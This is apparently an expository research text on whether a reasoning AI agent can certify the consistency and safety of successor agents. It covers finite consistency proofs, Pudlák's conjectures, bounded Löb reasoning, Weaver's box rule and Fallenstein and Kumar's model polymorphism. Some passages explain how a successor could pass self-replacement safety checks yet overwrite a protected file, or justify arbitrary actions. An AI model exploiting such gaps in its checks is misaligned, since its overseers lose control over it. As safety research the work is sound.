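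This reply explains why a mathematician who accepts the axioms of PA may find the argument convincing, but it doesn't help a parent that is unsure about T. The argument needs the axioms to be true, and anyone who already believes they are can conclude that T is consistent without a selector proof. The finite object is no evidence either, because inconsistent theories have one too. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, shows that T has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W exactly when a weak base theory proves that W is consistent if T is. When W is T itself, this condition holds trivially. Gadsby adds that selector proofs obtained in this way are not the kind of mathematical argument that Artemov has in mind, but Artemov's kind uses partial truth definitions, which work equally well with false axioms.

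In *Provability of Consistency*, a mailing-list post about earlier work by Artemov, Freund (2019) objects that the separate sentences also achieve less than Con(PA) would. Con(PA) supports the earlier argument that universal theorems are true, but the separate sentences do not support it inside PA, because the counterexample might be a nonstandard number. This matters less to the parent, which only wants to know about proofs up to a fixed length, and the single sentence Con_T(n) covers those.

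### What an agent that trusts T can gain

The proof does help an agent that already treats everything it proves in T as true. Such an agent cannot prove Con(T), even if its designers are confident that T is consistent. But it can prove Con_T(10^9) in about 10^11 symbols and then use it like any other theorem, for example to conclude that a program limited to 10^9 symbols of proof in T will never derive 0=1. The agent has learned that its trust in T extends to this claim about T's own proofs. If T has a contradiction of fewer than 10^9 symbols, the conclusion is false, but then the agent was already wrong to trust T.

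If the agent adds Con(T) as an axiom, it can prove Con_T(n) for any n much more briefly, in a number of symbols that grows only with log n. But this axiom is a new assumption, and adding even the true axiom Con(S) to a theory like S + not-d(10^100) produces a contradiction short enough for the agent to reach. The longer proof adds no axiom to T, so it leaves c(T) unchanged.

The method does not extend to every theory a successor might use, such as T + Con(T). By Gadsby's result, T has no selector proof of the consistency of that theory, or of any consistent theory that contains it. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* describes proofs in T of each finite consistency statement for T + Con(T), assuming that this theory is consistent, but these proofs search through all the strings and are exponentially long. An agent that trusts only T can therefore use partial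 truth definitions to certify a successor that reasons in T, but not one that has added Con(T).

*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes a doubter, Ulphia, who finds only finite statements meaningful, such as "the shortest contradiction in PA has more than n symbols." If someone proved this statement from principles she already accepts, with n near the limit of what is feasible, she would presumably agree that looking for a contradiction in PA is a waste of time. If she doubts PA, a proof that uses all of it won't persuade her. She needs a proof in a weaker theory that she has other reasons to trust, such as primitive recursive arithmetic or bounded arithmetic.

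## Proving the bound in a weaker theory that the agent already trusts

The parent can ask for the same thing as Ulphia. Let S be a theory that the parent trusts and T the theory that its successor will use, and call a proof of Con_T(n) in S a certificate for T up to n. A certificate gives the parent evidence about T, which a proof of Con_T(n) in T did not. Con_T(n) is a universal claim, so the earlier argument about such claims applies to its proof in S. Suppose the certificate has k symbols, and any contradiction in T of at most n symbols could be verified in S within q symbols. Then Con_T(n) is true as long as c(S) is greater than about k + q. This condition is stronger than Con_T(n) when S and T are the same theory, but otherwise it concerns only S. If k and q are both 10^14, for example, the parent has to trust S for proofs of up to about 2 × 10^14 symbols, and it needs no opinion about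 the axioms of T.

### Trusting a theory that proves full consistency

Certificates are shortest when S proves Con(T) outright, because the bound for any particular n then follows by substituting its numeral. ZFC proves Con(PA) by constructing the set of whole numbers and showing that PA's axioms are true of it. A parent that trusts ZFC can therefore certify PA up to 10^96 with little more than this one proof.

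A proof in ZFC won't help anyone who doubts PA, since ZFC assumes far more. Timothy Chow recalls in *The Consistency of Arithmetic* that Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, said in a 2010 lecture that he seriously suspected someone might find a contradiction in PA. A year later Edward Nelson of Princeton announced a contradiction in a small part of PRA, a theory much weaker than PA. He withdrew the claim after Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found an error.

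Chow's main answer to the doubters is Gentzen's 1930s proof of Con(PA). It needs only PRA and one further principle about ordinals such as ω, ω·2 + 5 and ω^ω, where ω is larger than every whole number. The principle is that if a program prints a sequence of these ordinals that never increases, the sequence eventually stops changing. For instance, the program may drop from ω to a million, but from there it can drop at most a million more times. PRA with this principle is neither weaker nor stronger than PA, so the proof isn't circular. Voevodsky was not convinced that the principle is self-evident. Chow replies that Gentzen justified it by an induction that is quite ordinary by mathematical standards, though he grants that people can reasonably dispute whether it avoids all reasoning about the infinite.

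If T contains all of S, a consistent S cannot prove Con(T), because Con(T) would imply Con(S), which S cannot prove. A parent that wants a successor at least as strong as itself can therefore hope to prove only finite statements, each ruling out contradictions in T up to a particular length n. The same limit applies to a doubter who accepts only a very weak theory.

### Bounded arithmetic

The usual choice for such a weak theory is Buss's S^1_2. It has addition, multiplication, a symbol |x| for the number of binary digits of x, and an operation x # y, defined as 2^(|x|·|y|). Since x # y has about |x|·|y| binary digits, applying # a fixed number of times makes numbers only polynomially longer. S^1_2 has no symbol for 2^x and cannot prove that 2^x exists for every x. If x is 10^96, then 2^x has more than 10^96 binary digits, so nobody could write it down.

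S^1_2 also restricts induction. In PA, it is enough to show that 0 has a property and that x + 1 has it whenever x does, which takes a thousand steps to get from 0 to 1,000. In S^1_2, one has to show that x has the property whenever x/2, rounded down, has it. Getting from 0 to 1,000 then takes ten steps, and getting to 10^96 takes 319. The property must also have the form that the finite reflection principle covers, namely that some y of limited length passes a quick check together with x.

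Buss's witnessing theorem connects these restrictions with computation. If S^1_2 proves that for every x there is a y with A(x, y), where A is a property of this form, then some polynomial-time algorithm finds such a y for each x. Pudlák gives the example of a search that takes a number and either confirms that it is prime or finds a proper factor. This search always has an answer. If S^1_2 could prove that it does, using a fast test for primes, then numbers could be factored in polynomial time.

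The parent therefore assumes little when it trusts S^1_2, and it can assume even less. *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson* (Visser, 2026) describes a result of Pudlák's about Robinson arithmetic, which is too weak to prove that x + y equals y + x. Solovay's method, which also produced the doubling trick, can be used to define a class of numbers in Robinson arithmetic for which all the axioms of S^1_2 hold. Any contradiction in S^1_2 can therefore be turned into a contradiction in Robinson arithmetic that is at most polynomially longer. S^1_2 is weak, but it can express arguments about proofs in a natural way, and Visser prefers it as the base theory for Gödel's second theorem.

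### Pudlák's conjectures

Checking every string would give S a certificate of exponential length. Let us say that S has short certificates for T if some polynomial in n bounds the length of the shortest certificate for every n. In 1986 Pudlák conjectured:

> For every S, there is a T for which S has no short certificates.

Here S and T are consistent theories of arithmetic that contain S^1_2 and have axioms that a computer can recognise in polynomial time. A stronger conjecture is that S has no short certificates for any T that proves Con(S). PA proves that S^1_2 is consistent, so if the conjecture is true, S^1_2 has no short certificates for PA. S would also have none for S + Con(S), the theory of a successor that has added one natural and presumably true axiom.

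Pudlák supports this choice of condition by considering what would follow if it were wrong. Suppose every S had short certificates for S + Con(S). Then S + Con(S) would have them for the next theory up, which adds the consistency of S + Con(S) as an axiom. If that next theory had a contradiction of n symbols, S + Con(S) could verify it and so contradict its own certificate. S + Con(S) would then have a contradiction of polynomial length, which S's certificates already rule out. S could therefore combine the two sets of certificates into short certificates for the next theory, and repeating the argument would give it short certificates for the theory at every finite level.

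Pudlák's other reasons come from experience. Allowing a larger class of formulas in proofs usually seems to make some proofs much shorter, and logicians have proved this for a few weak systems. There also seems to be no limit to how expressive formulas can become. He acknowledges that none of this is formal evidence.

Under the conjecture, for each polynomial, the shortest certificate exceeds it at infinitely many n. There could still be a short certificate for the particular n that the parent needs, but the parent also has to find it. Pudlák separately conjectures that for every S there is a T for which no algorithm can construct the certificates in time polynomial in n. This is weaker than the conjecture about length, because even short certificates might be hard to find, but it would be just as bad for the parent.

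He similarly conjectures that for every S, there is a T such that S has no polynomial-length proofs of the finite reflection principle for T. The parent needs this principle for claims that a search will succeed. Short proofs of reflection would give short certificates, so the conjecture about certificates implies the one about reflection. The converse is not known, so a parent might be able to certify with a short proof that its successor won't reach a contradiction, but be unable to certify that the plans it proves to exist really do exist.

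### Why a proof would separate NP from coNP

Proving Pudlák's conjecture about certificates would settle some of the main open questions about computation. Krajíček and Pudlák showed in 1989 that the conjecture holds exactly if no length-optimal propositional proof system exists. A propositional proof system is a method of proving tautologies, which are formulas built from variables with "and", "or" and "not" that are true whichever variables are true, such as "p or not p". Any method counts if it is sound, can prove every tautology, and has proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. A system is length-optimal if its shortest proofs are at most polynomially longer than those in any other such system.

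Both directions of their argument translate between proofs about T and proofs of tautologies. One can translate Con_T(n) into a tautology of size polynomial in n. Its variables are the binary digits of a string, and it states that the string is not a proof of a contradiction in T.

Suppose P is a length-optimal proof system. For any consistent T, some proof system takes the tautologies expressing Con_T(n) as axioms, so P must have polynomial-length proofs of them. Now let S be S^1_2 with the added axiom "every formula that has a proof in P is a tautology". In S, one can verify the P-proof and apply the axiom to derive Con_T(n). The same S therefore has short proofs of Con_T(n) for every consistent T, which contradicts the conjecture.

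Suppose instead that some S has short certificates for every consistent T. This gives a proof system in which a proof of a formula is an S-proof that the formula is a tautology. To compare it with another system Q, let T be S^1_2 with the axiom that every formula with a proof in Q is a tautology. If Q proved a formula that was false for some values of its variables, T would have a contradiction of polynomial length. S has a short certificate that T has no contradiction of that length, so S can prove that any formula with a Q-proof is a tautology, using only polynomially more symbols than the Q-proof. The new system is therefore length-optimal.

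A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every correct "yes" has a polynomial-length proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and to coNP if every correct "no" has such a proof. "Is this formula a tautology?" belongs to coNP, because values that make the formula false prove a "no". If NP and coNP were the same class, some proof system would have polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies. That system would be length-optimal, because no other system could improve on it by more than a polynomial. So if no length-optimal system exists, NP and coNP differ, and therefore P, the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, differs from NP.

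Monroe (2026), in *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints*, still treated the nonexistence of length-optimal systems as an open conjecture in October 2026. Let BB(k) be the largest number of steps taken by any k-state Turing machine that eventually halts when started on a blank tape. For large enough k, some k-state machine searches for contradictions in T and halts only if it finds one. If it is still running after BB(k) steps, it will never halt, so T is consistent. A true axiom that gives the value of BB(k) therefore implies Con(T), provided the theory also has exponentiation. Monroe proves that no length-optimal system exists if and only if every sound S lacks short certificates for the theories with these axioms, once k is large enough. A successor that adopts a true axiom about Turing machines could therefore have no short certificate.

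Pudlák shows that if NP and coNP were equal, some S would have short certificates for every consistent T. But he builds this S by adding a huge collection of true finite statements as axioms, and they are true because a particular machine accepts only true statements. The parent would have to trust that machine before it could treat the certificates as evidence.

### Extensions that are cheap to certify

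Some extensions of S have short certificates, even though their new axioms are unprovable in S. In the simplest case, one can reinterpret the terms of S + φ so that S proves every translated axiom. Emil Jeřábek pointed out that such a translation turns a contradiction of n symbols in S + φ into one of at most p(n) symbols in S, for some polynomial p. If S also has short proofs of its own finite consistency, as finitely axiomatised sequential theories do, then S can prove Con_S(p(n)) and conclude that S + φ has no contradiction of n symbols.

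Monroe (2026), in *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories*, shows that the translation is unnecessary. It is enough for S^1_2 to prove "if S is consistent, so is S + φ", which means that for every contradiction in S + φ there is a contradiction in S. By Parikh's theorem, whenever bounded arithmetic proves that such an object exists, it can also prove a limit on the object's size, written using only the theory's own operations. Those operations make numbers at most polynomially longer, so S^1_2 also proves that a contradiction of n symbols in S + φ gives one of at most q(n) symbols in S, for some polynomial q. The rest of the argument is the same.

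The certificate consists of a short proof that Con_S(q(n)) implies Con_(S+φ)(n) and a much longer proof of Con_S(q(n)) in S. The short proof is one general theorem with a numeral substituted, so its length is polynomial in the number of digits of n. The longer proof is no evidence about S, and a parent that is confident of S could omit it and assume Con_S(q(n)) as an axiom. It could then certify S + φ even for n = 10^96.

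This shortcut requires more than feasible consistency. If q(n) is n^3, the parent has to assume that S has no contradiction of 10^288 symbols or fewer. If S were inconsistent and its shortest contradiction had 10^100 symbols, that assumption would be false, even though no agent could ever write the contradiction.

Monroe's theorem does not require φ to be true. Let φ be the sentence "S is inconsistent". By Gödel's second theorem, adding φ to a consistent S produces no contradiction, and S^1_2 can prove this. So S has short certificates for S + "S is inconsistent", even though the new axiom is false if S is consistent. Pudlák's stronger conjecture implies that S has no short certificates for S + Con(S), even though that new axiom is true if S is consistent. A parent with a consistent S that chose its successor's axioms by how short the certificates were would therefore choose the false axiom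 if the conjecture holds.

In July 2026 Monroe had stated the theorem more broadly, using elementary arithmetic (EA), in which 2^x exists for every x, instead of S^1_2. Monroe also conjectured the converse, that for true φ, S has short certificates for S + φ *only* if EA proves that adding φ to S preserves consistency. Monroe withdrew both in the later version. Parikh's theorem gives no polynomial limit once exponentiation is available, so the broader theorem is now an open question. Pavel Hrubeš constructed a sentence that shows the converse is false.

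Let S be finitely axiomatised and sequential, and let U be any consistent theory that extends S, however strong. Hrubeš used self-reference to obtain a sentence φ that S proves equivalent to this:

> For every proof of φ in U, of length m, S has a proof of not-φ of length at most 2^m.

This φ is true, but U cannot prove it. S still has short certificates for S + φ. A contradiction of about n symbols in S + φ amounts to an S-proof of not-φ of about the same length, and S can rule out such a proof as follows, with lengths counted in binary symbols.

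1. Suppose S has a proof of not-φ of length at most n.
2. For any U-proof of φ of length log n or more, 2^m is at least n, so the supposed proof is short enough to satisfy the condition in φ.
3. Fewer than n strings are shorter than log n. S can check each one and confirm that it is not a U-proof of φ. Hence φ holds.
4. Writing out steps 2 and 3 gives an S-proof of φ of polynomial length. With the supposed proof of not-φ, this makes a contradiction in S.
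5. S has a proof of polynomial length that it has no contradiction that short. The supposition in step 1 is therefore false.

To refute the converse, Monroe takes an S that contains EA and lets U be S + Con(S). If EA proved that adding φ to S preserves consistency, U would prove that S + φ is consistent. S also proves that if φ is false, S can verify a counterexample, which makes S + φ inconsistent. So U would prove φ, but Hrubeš chose a φ that U does not prove. Nobody has a general criterion for which true axioms are easy to certify.

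Hrubeš's sentence is artificial, but Freund and Pakhomov found a more natural example for PA. Con(PA) is equivalent to the claim that for every x, the part of PA with x levels of induction is consistent. Sy-David Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann weakened this to "slow consistency", the claim that for every x, *if the computation of F(x) ends*, the part with x levels is consistent. F is a computable function that grows too fast for PA to prove that its computation always ends. F(0) is 1, but F(1) is far larger than Parikh's θ. PA cannot prove slow consistency, and it cannot prove Con(PA) even with slow consistency added as an axiom.

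PA has short certificates for PA + slow consistency. A weak part of PA proves that if the computation of F(x) ends, then PA + slow consistency has no contradiction of at most x symbols, and for each particular n, PA has a proof of polynomial length that the computation of F(n) ends. The computation is too long to carry out, so the proof uses Gentzen's method for proving induction along larger and larger ordinals. Each round replaces a property with a more complicated one and reaches one exponential further, much as in the doubling trick. Freund and Pakhomov note the similarity and rewrite the formulas so that they don't double in length at every round.

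The method does not extend to ordinary consistency. If PA proved the same link between F(x) and contradictions in PA + Con(PA), then PA + Con(PA) would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

### How far a certificate could reach

Chow concludes that, if Pudlák's conjectures hold, any certificate for PA in a weak theory that Ulphia accepts may rule out only contradictions much shorter than the certificate itself. She could read the whole certificate and still have reason to search for a contradiction just as long.

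Part of this is true without the conjectures. If S is part of T, every certificate is also a proof in T, so Pudlák's lower bound for self-proofs applies to it. These certificates are therefore never much shorter than the contradictions they exclude, and the conjectures concern how much longer they are.

The conjectures imply only that the proof length has no polynomial bound, but it may well be exponential. Monroe conjectures this for axioms stating that a particular long string has no description much shorter than itself, which is true of almost all long strings. The table gives the largest n that the parent could certify under three possible proof lengths: the length assumed for a self-proof by partial truth definitions, a polynomial length of n^3, and an exponential length of 2^(n/1000).

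| Symbols the parent can write | n at cost 100n | n at cost n^3 | n at cost 2^(n/1000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 10^13 | 100,000 | about 49,800 |
| 10^30 | 10^28 | 10^10 | about 99,700 |
| 10^96 | 10^94 | 10^32 | about 318,900 |

If the resources needed to prove the bound grow exponentially with n, doubling the parent's resources adds only 1,000 symbols to n. With all the energy in the visible universe, the parent could certify the successor's theory up to about 319,000 symbols. A successor that writes a million symbols a second would pass that limit in about a third of a second.

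For a parent with modest resources, whether the certificate's length grows polynomially or exponentially matters less than one might expect. With 10^15 symbols, a certificate of length n^3 can rule out contradictions only about twice as long as the exponential one can, and neither would cover the contradiction of a few hundred thousand symbols that the doubling trick produces.

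## Passing trust down a chain of bounded agents

An agent that already trusts T needs no certificate for it, but it still has trouble relying on results it hasn't recently proved itself, such as those in its own records or those reported by another agent that reasons in T.

### A note from one's past self

*Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a 2015 workshop, describes an agent that has nearly run out of storage. It proves a difficult claim A, writes A in a notebook and deletes the proof. When it needs A again a week later, it knows from the note that it once had a proof of A in T, so it can prove Prov_T(A). But by Löb's theorem it generally can't infer A from this, so it has to find the proof again.

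The agent knows a little more than that A has a proof. Since it knows roughly how much it can write, it also knows that the proof had at most n symbols, for some n. So we could give it this rule, for every sentence A and every number n:

> If A has a proof of at most n symbols, then A.

If the rule covered only proofs in the original T, it would add no new theorems, because T can already prove each instance by checking every string of at most n symbols. If one of the strings is a proof of A, then T proves A. If none is, the "if" part of the instance is false. But last week's proof may itself have relied on an older note, so the rule also has to cover proofs that use the rule, which makes it dangerous.

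### Why the rule cannot be cheap

Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length:

> Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Suppose T proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) holds. Then there is a number K such that T proves p(k) for every k greater than K.

T must be able to write the number k in about log k symbols and to join two proofs with few extra symbols. There must also be a function E such that whenever T has a proof of m symbols, T can prove in at most E(m) symbols that this proof exists. "Fast enough" means that for every constant c, f(k) exceeds E(c log k) once k is large enough. If E(m) is at most a fixed power of m, then f(k) = k is fast enough.

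Critch applies the theorem to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program called FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent will cooperate. Let p(k) be the statement that two FairBots with limit k cooperate with each other. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, both programs find it and cooperate, which makes p(k) true. So the theorem applies, and the two FairBots cooperate for large enough k. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch concludes that infinite computing power does not cause the strange behaviour of agents that reason about themselves.

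Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, objects that K might be a nonstandard number, in which case no real program would run long enough to cooperate. This seems mistaken, since K comes from comparing the lengths of particular proofs that one can write down and is therefore an ordinary number, though possibly a large one.

Critch's theorem assumes a single proof that covers every k, while the notebook rule is a separate axiom for each n, but much the same argument works. Let T include the rule and, as in the artificial theories, let d(k) be a sentence that T proves equivalent to "T has no proof of d(k) with at most k symbols". Assume that T can verify a proof of k symbols in fewer than k^2 symbols.

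1. Suppose d(k) has a proof of at most k symbols. T can then prove in k^2 symbols that this proof exists, which contradicts d(k). Together the two proofs make a contradiction of k + k^2 symbols plus a small multiple of log k. For large k this is less than k^3. T can prove all of this once, for every large k.
2. Apply the rule to the sentence 0=1 with n = k^3. It follows that 0=1 has no proof of at most k^3 symbols. By line 1, d(k) then has no proof of at most k symbols. But that is what d(k) states, so T has now proved d(k).
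3. Only the numerals in this proof depend on k, so its length is a constant plus a multiple of log k. For large k, that is less than k.
4. So d(k) does have a proof of at most k symbols. T can verify it in k^2 symbols, which contradicts d(k).

The contradiction need not be long. Suppose the proof in line 2 takes a little over a million symbols, and let k be two million. The contradiction then has about 4 × 10^12 symbols, which a successor that writes 10^15 symbols a year would produce in a day and a half. The cheap rule therefore makes T inconsistent within reach of the agent, even if T was consistent before. (Friedman's lower bound gives the same warning. For the sentence 0=1 the rule amounts to Con_T(n), and a theory with no short contradiction cannot prove Con_T(n) in about log n symbols.)

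### Paying for each use

The argument fails if each use of the rule takes at least n symbols. Line 2 then takes at least k^3 symbols, so the proof of d(k) is longer than k, and d(k) is true after all. Choosing a different length doesn't help, because line 1 always needs an n greater than k.

We would need false axioms to make the agent take about n steps to get from the note to A by lowering the bound one symbol at a time. The axioms would state that if A has a proof of at most n symbols, it also has one of at most n − 1. But if 0=0 is an axiom of T, it has a proof of three symbols. The new axiom would give it a proof of at most two, and no string that short contains 0=0.

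It is safer to pad each instance of the rule with filler until it has n symbols, or to count it as n symbols whenever the agent uses it. But the instances are still new axioms, and blocking one route to a contradiction doesn't rule out others.

In fact no new axiom is necessary. For finitely axiomatised sequential theories with the C-rule, Pudlák's proofs of finite consistency statements, whose length is proportional to n, also yield the notebook rule:

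1. Add not-A to T. The enlarged theory is still finitely axiomatised and sequential, so it proves its own finite consistency statement in a constant times n symbols.
2. T therefore proves that if A is false, T + not-A has no contradiction of, say, n + 1,000 symbols.
3. If A had a proof in T of at most n symbols, adding the axiom not-A to it would give a contradiction in T + not-A that is only slightly longer than n.
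4. So if A has such a proof, A is true.

The whole derivation takes Cn symbols for some constant C, as long as A is short compared with n. Since the rule is now a theorem of T, proofs that use it are ordinary proofs in T, and c(T) stays the same. The restriction to finitely many axioms matters little in practice, because an agent that wants to use ZFC can instead use NBG, a finitely axiomatised set theory that proves the same theorems about sets.

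Trusting the note saves the agent from having to search. Suppose the lost proof had 10^6 symbols and C is 10. Trusting the note takes 10^7 symbols, while a blind search might have to go through 2^1,000,000 strings. Going through the note still takes ten times as many symbols as the lost proof did, so an agent with room to keep the old proof would use fewer symbols by rereading it.

The agent should also write the length of the proof next to the claim. Otherwise it has to use a bound on everything it could have written. If that bound is 10^9 symbols, trusting the note takes 10^10 symbols instead of 10^7. When the agent copies a note, it should copy the original length too, because its own derivation is already ten times longer. An agent with many notes can do most of the work once. Pudlák's truth definitions allow a general lemma that covers every sufficiently simple A with a proof of at most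 n symbols, after which each further note takes few additional symbols.

### How trust runs out along a chain

A parent is in a similar position with its successor, except that it has to trust the successor's notes before they are written. Suppose the successor acts only on proofs of at most n symbols, with all their lemmas written out. The parent needs to prove that, for every action b, if "b leads to G" has a proof of at most n symbols, then b leads to G. This proof again takes about Cn symbols, so a parent that can write N symbols can vouch only for a successor with a limit of at most about N/C.

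The successor can build an agent of its own only if it has a proof of at most N/C symbols that doing so leads to G, so that agent's limit is at most N/C^2. If N is 10^12 and C is 10, the limits are 10^11, 10^10, 10^9 and so on, reaching a single symbol after twelve generations. In practice the chain ends sooner, because a proof about anything in the real world needs far more than one symbol. The table also shows when the limit reaches a million symbols.

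| First agent's budget | C | Generations until the limit is 10^6 | Generations until the limit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| 10^12 | 100 | 3 | 6 |
| 10^96 | 10 | 90 | 96 |
| 10^96 | 100 | 45 | 48 |

An agent can also have trouble relying on a copy of itself. *Vingean Reflection* describes an agent that sees an exact copy of itself make the same difficult decision and wants to save time by doing what the copy did. Under the costly rule, it can do so only if the copy's proof had at most N/C symbols. If the copy needed its whole budget, the agent must work out the decision itself.

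The value of C matters a great deal, and nobody has computed it for a realistic proof system. Pudlák's lower bound, about n/(log n)^2, doesn't exclude a C below 1. If C were below 1, a parent could vouch for a successor with a higher limit than its own, and the chain would never run out. Such a low C seems optimistic for the known construction, which has to define truth for increasingly complicated formulas as n grows.

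Better hardware in later generations helps only if someone outside the chain, such as the human designers, raises the limit on proof length in each generation. Suppose C is 10 and each generation can write ten times as much as the one before. Each agent could then vouch for a successor with ten times the limit that its own parent could vouch for, but the first parent approved only a successor that acts on proofs of at most 10^11 symbols. Raising that limit is itself an action, so the successor would need a proof of at most 10^11 symbols that the higher limit is safe. A proof that covers a limit of 10^12 takes 10^13 symbols. Giving the first parent more time does help, but each tenfold increase adds only one generation.

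The chain can go on much longer if the agents can't redesign their own checks. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, discuss an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. In the simplest safe design, the system accepts a new version only if there is a proof that it won't overwrite the file until it is replaced, and only if it leaves the replacement mechanism unchanged. The designers then have to verify the mechanism only once.

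This design works well with a length limit. A parent with 10^12 symbols can prove the rule for n = 10^11 once and build a mechanism that accepts only proofs up to that length. Every later version contains the same mechanism, so the one proof covers any number of them. But no descendant can ever change the theory, the proof checker or the limit.

Milawa, an existing proof checker, is more flexible. According to Fallenstein and Kumar, it accepts a new version of itself if given a proof that the old version can prove everything the new one can. A consistent checker therefore never accepts an inconsistent replacement. But if the old checker has a contradiction that is too long to reach, the new one may have a much shorter one, because the condition doesn't limit the length of proofs.

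### Counting the links

All the agents in the shrinking chain use the same theory with no new axioms. If they may add axioms, a short proof is again enough to trust a successor. Let T_0 be T, and let T_1 be T plus the notebook rule for proofs in T_0 only. Let T_2 be T plus the rule for proofs in T_1, and so on. As before, T can prove every instance of each rule by checking finitely many strings, so all these theories have the same theorems as T. An agent at level 10^100 can vouch for a successor one level down with the same length limit, and this takes only a few copies of some numerals. Its descendants will not run out of levels, and unlike with the full reflection principles, they don't lose any theorems.

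Fallenstein's *Naturalistic trust among AIs* explains why some quantity must decrease with each step back along a chain of trust. Suppose a young mathematician knows a theorem because her thesis advisor proved it, but the advisor's proof was that her own advisor had proved it, and so on through an infinite line of advisors, none of whom proved the theorem directly. A decreasing quantity rules this out because the chain has to end at someone who did. That quantity is the level when levels are numbered, and the length of the proof under the rule that makes each proof C times as long as the one it relies on.

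The levels have a serious disadvantage for a theory that is only feasibly consistent. Let T be S + not-d(10^100). The rule at level 1 gives T a short contradiction, just as the reflection principle for d(10^100) did, because the false axiom means that S has a proof of d(10^100) with at most 10^100 symbols. Capping n at a length that agents can write would block this derivation, though there might be others.

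The slow rule adds nothing to T, so it can't shorten the shortest proof of a contradiction. An agent that isn't sure its theory is consistent has good reason to use this rule despite the extra time it takes.

### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Weaver avoids both length limits and levels by changing what counts as permission to act. His simplest suggestion is that if A permits an action, then "A is provable" permits it too, and so does "it is provable that A is provable". This solves the notebook problem. But an agent cannot use another agent's announcement of A if the announcement doesn't specify how many times "it is provable that" belongs in front. It also cannot act on a proof of "A, or A is provable", although either half alone would be enough.

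Weaver therefore adds a new predicate, □, to the theory. □A means that A is *assertible*, meaning that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. One axiom is that A implies □A. The theory omits the converse, because adopting it would mean accepting every justification, including those that depend on the converse itself. Without the converse, even the sentence L, defined as "L is not assertible", causes no contradiction. Assuming L gives □L by the axiom, which contradicts L, so L is false. Deriving a contradiction from that would also require the converse for L, that □L implies L. The theory also rejects the law of excluded middle, "A or not A", for sentences that contain □.

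The enlarged theory proves that everything it proves is assertible. The proof is the usual informal argument for consistency, with "assertible" in place of "true". The agent then follows what Weaver calls the box rule, which lets it take any action given □A ("A is assertible") that it could take given A. When it reads its old note, it infers □A from A's provability and acts on □A.

Approving a successor that acts for itself is harder. Weaver puts κ_1 boxes in front of the goal for the first agent, κ_2 for the second, and so on, and adds axioms that make each κ one greater than the next. Each agent can then approve the next one, and all of them use the same theory. No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all these axioms, since an infinite sequence of whole numbers cannot keep decreasing. But any proof uses only finitely many of the axioms, and any finite set of them can be satisfied, so no contradiction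 follows. Weaver admits that the construction is nonstandard and doubts that any standard solution exists. He also mentions the simpler option of letting the second agent prove theorems but never act.

None of this protects against a successor with an inconsistent theory, and the box rule can make the problem much worse. Suppose the successor uses Weaver's method with T = S + not-d(10^100).

1. From its false axiom, it quickly proves that S proves d(10^100).
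2. Everything provable is assertible, so it infers □d(10^100).
3. Not-d(10^100) is an axiom, so that is assertible too.
4. It follows that 0=1 is assertible, and therefore that "b leads to G" is assertible for every action b. By the box rule, the successor may do anything.

This takes a short argument and some copies of a numeral, yet adding □ barely shortens the shortest contradiction. Replacing every statement of the form □A in a contradiction with 0=0 yields, after small repairs, a contradiction in T. A correct guarantee that the successor will never reach 0=1 therefore does not stop it from justifying arbitrary acts.

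Consistency alone isn't enough for Weaver's method, which needs a base theory whose axioms are true. He points out that if the base theory is PA + "PA is inconsistent", the enlarged theory proves □(0=1). Until now the parent could ignore a short argument that T is inconsistent, because it was not a proof of 0=1 *in* T. If T can formalise the argument, the box rule makes it just as dangerous as a contradiction.

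### Model polymorphism

Fallenstein and Kumar wanted later versions of their operating system to be able to change the replacement mechanism too. They worked in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL), and used a description of HOL inside HOL. If there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations of set theory, then HOL has a model in which sentences keep their ordinary meaning. Any sentence provable in HOL is then true in that model, and therefore true.

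An agent can trust a proof in this way only if the proof does not assume the inaccessible cardinal. To trust proofs that assume t inaccessible cardinals, an agent has to assume t + 1, so a system that assumed five could approve only five generations.

Their solution, model polymorphism, makes the number of cardinals match the number of updates still to come. Let L(t) state that there are t such nested cardinals, and let Safe(t, v) state that version v, with all the versions it allows, behaves safely for t updates. The mechanism installs v only if it gets a proof of this:

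> For every t, if L(t), then Safe(t, v).

To see that the first version v_0 meets the same standard, assume L(t + 1).

1. The extra cardinal lets us trust any proof that the mechanism accepts. So every version that v_0 might install is safe for t updates.
2. Installing one of them uses up one update. So v_0 is safe for t + 1 updates, provided that it behaves well until then, which the designers verify separately.
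3. So L(t + 1) implies Safe(t + 1, v_0), which is the condition for v_0 itself.

Each step of trust uses up one cardinal and one update, so the numbers remaining stay equal and every version can apply the same test to the next. To conclude that v_0 is safe for any number of updates, the designers must assume L(t) for every t. This follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a stronger assumption that set theorists often study.

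Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the method in about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof script, but left its use in an actual self-modifying system for later. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that the work exposed difficulties that were not apparent from the theory, mostly with how HOL handles types. *Vingean Reflection* mentions a limitation of the method itself. The agent trusts a copy of itself with future decisions but not with the present one, so it still can't imitate a copy that has already decided.

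If the assumption about cardinals is true, the successor's theory is consistent. If it is false, the method does not reveal the problem, because the parent relies on the same assumption. Suppose HOL can refute the existence of five nested inaccessible cardinals. Then L(t) is false whenever t is 5 or more, and for those t the condition holds trivially. A version that behaves for four updates and overwrites the protected file after the fifth would pass the test. If HOL itself is inconsistent, any version can pass immediately.

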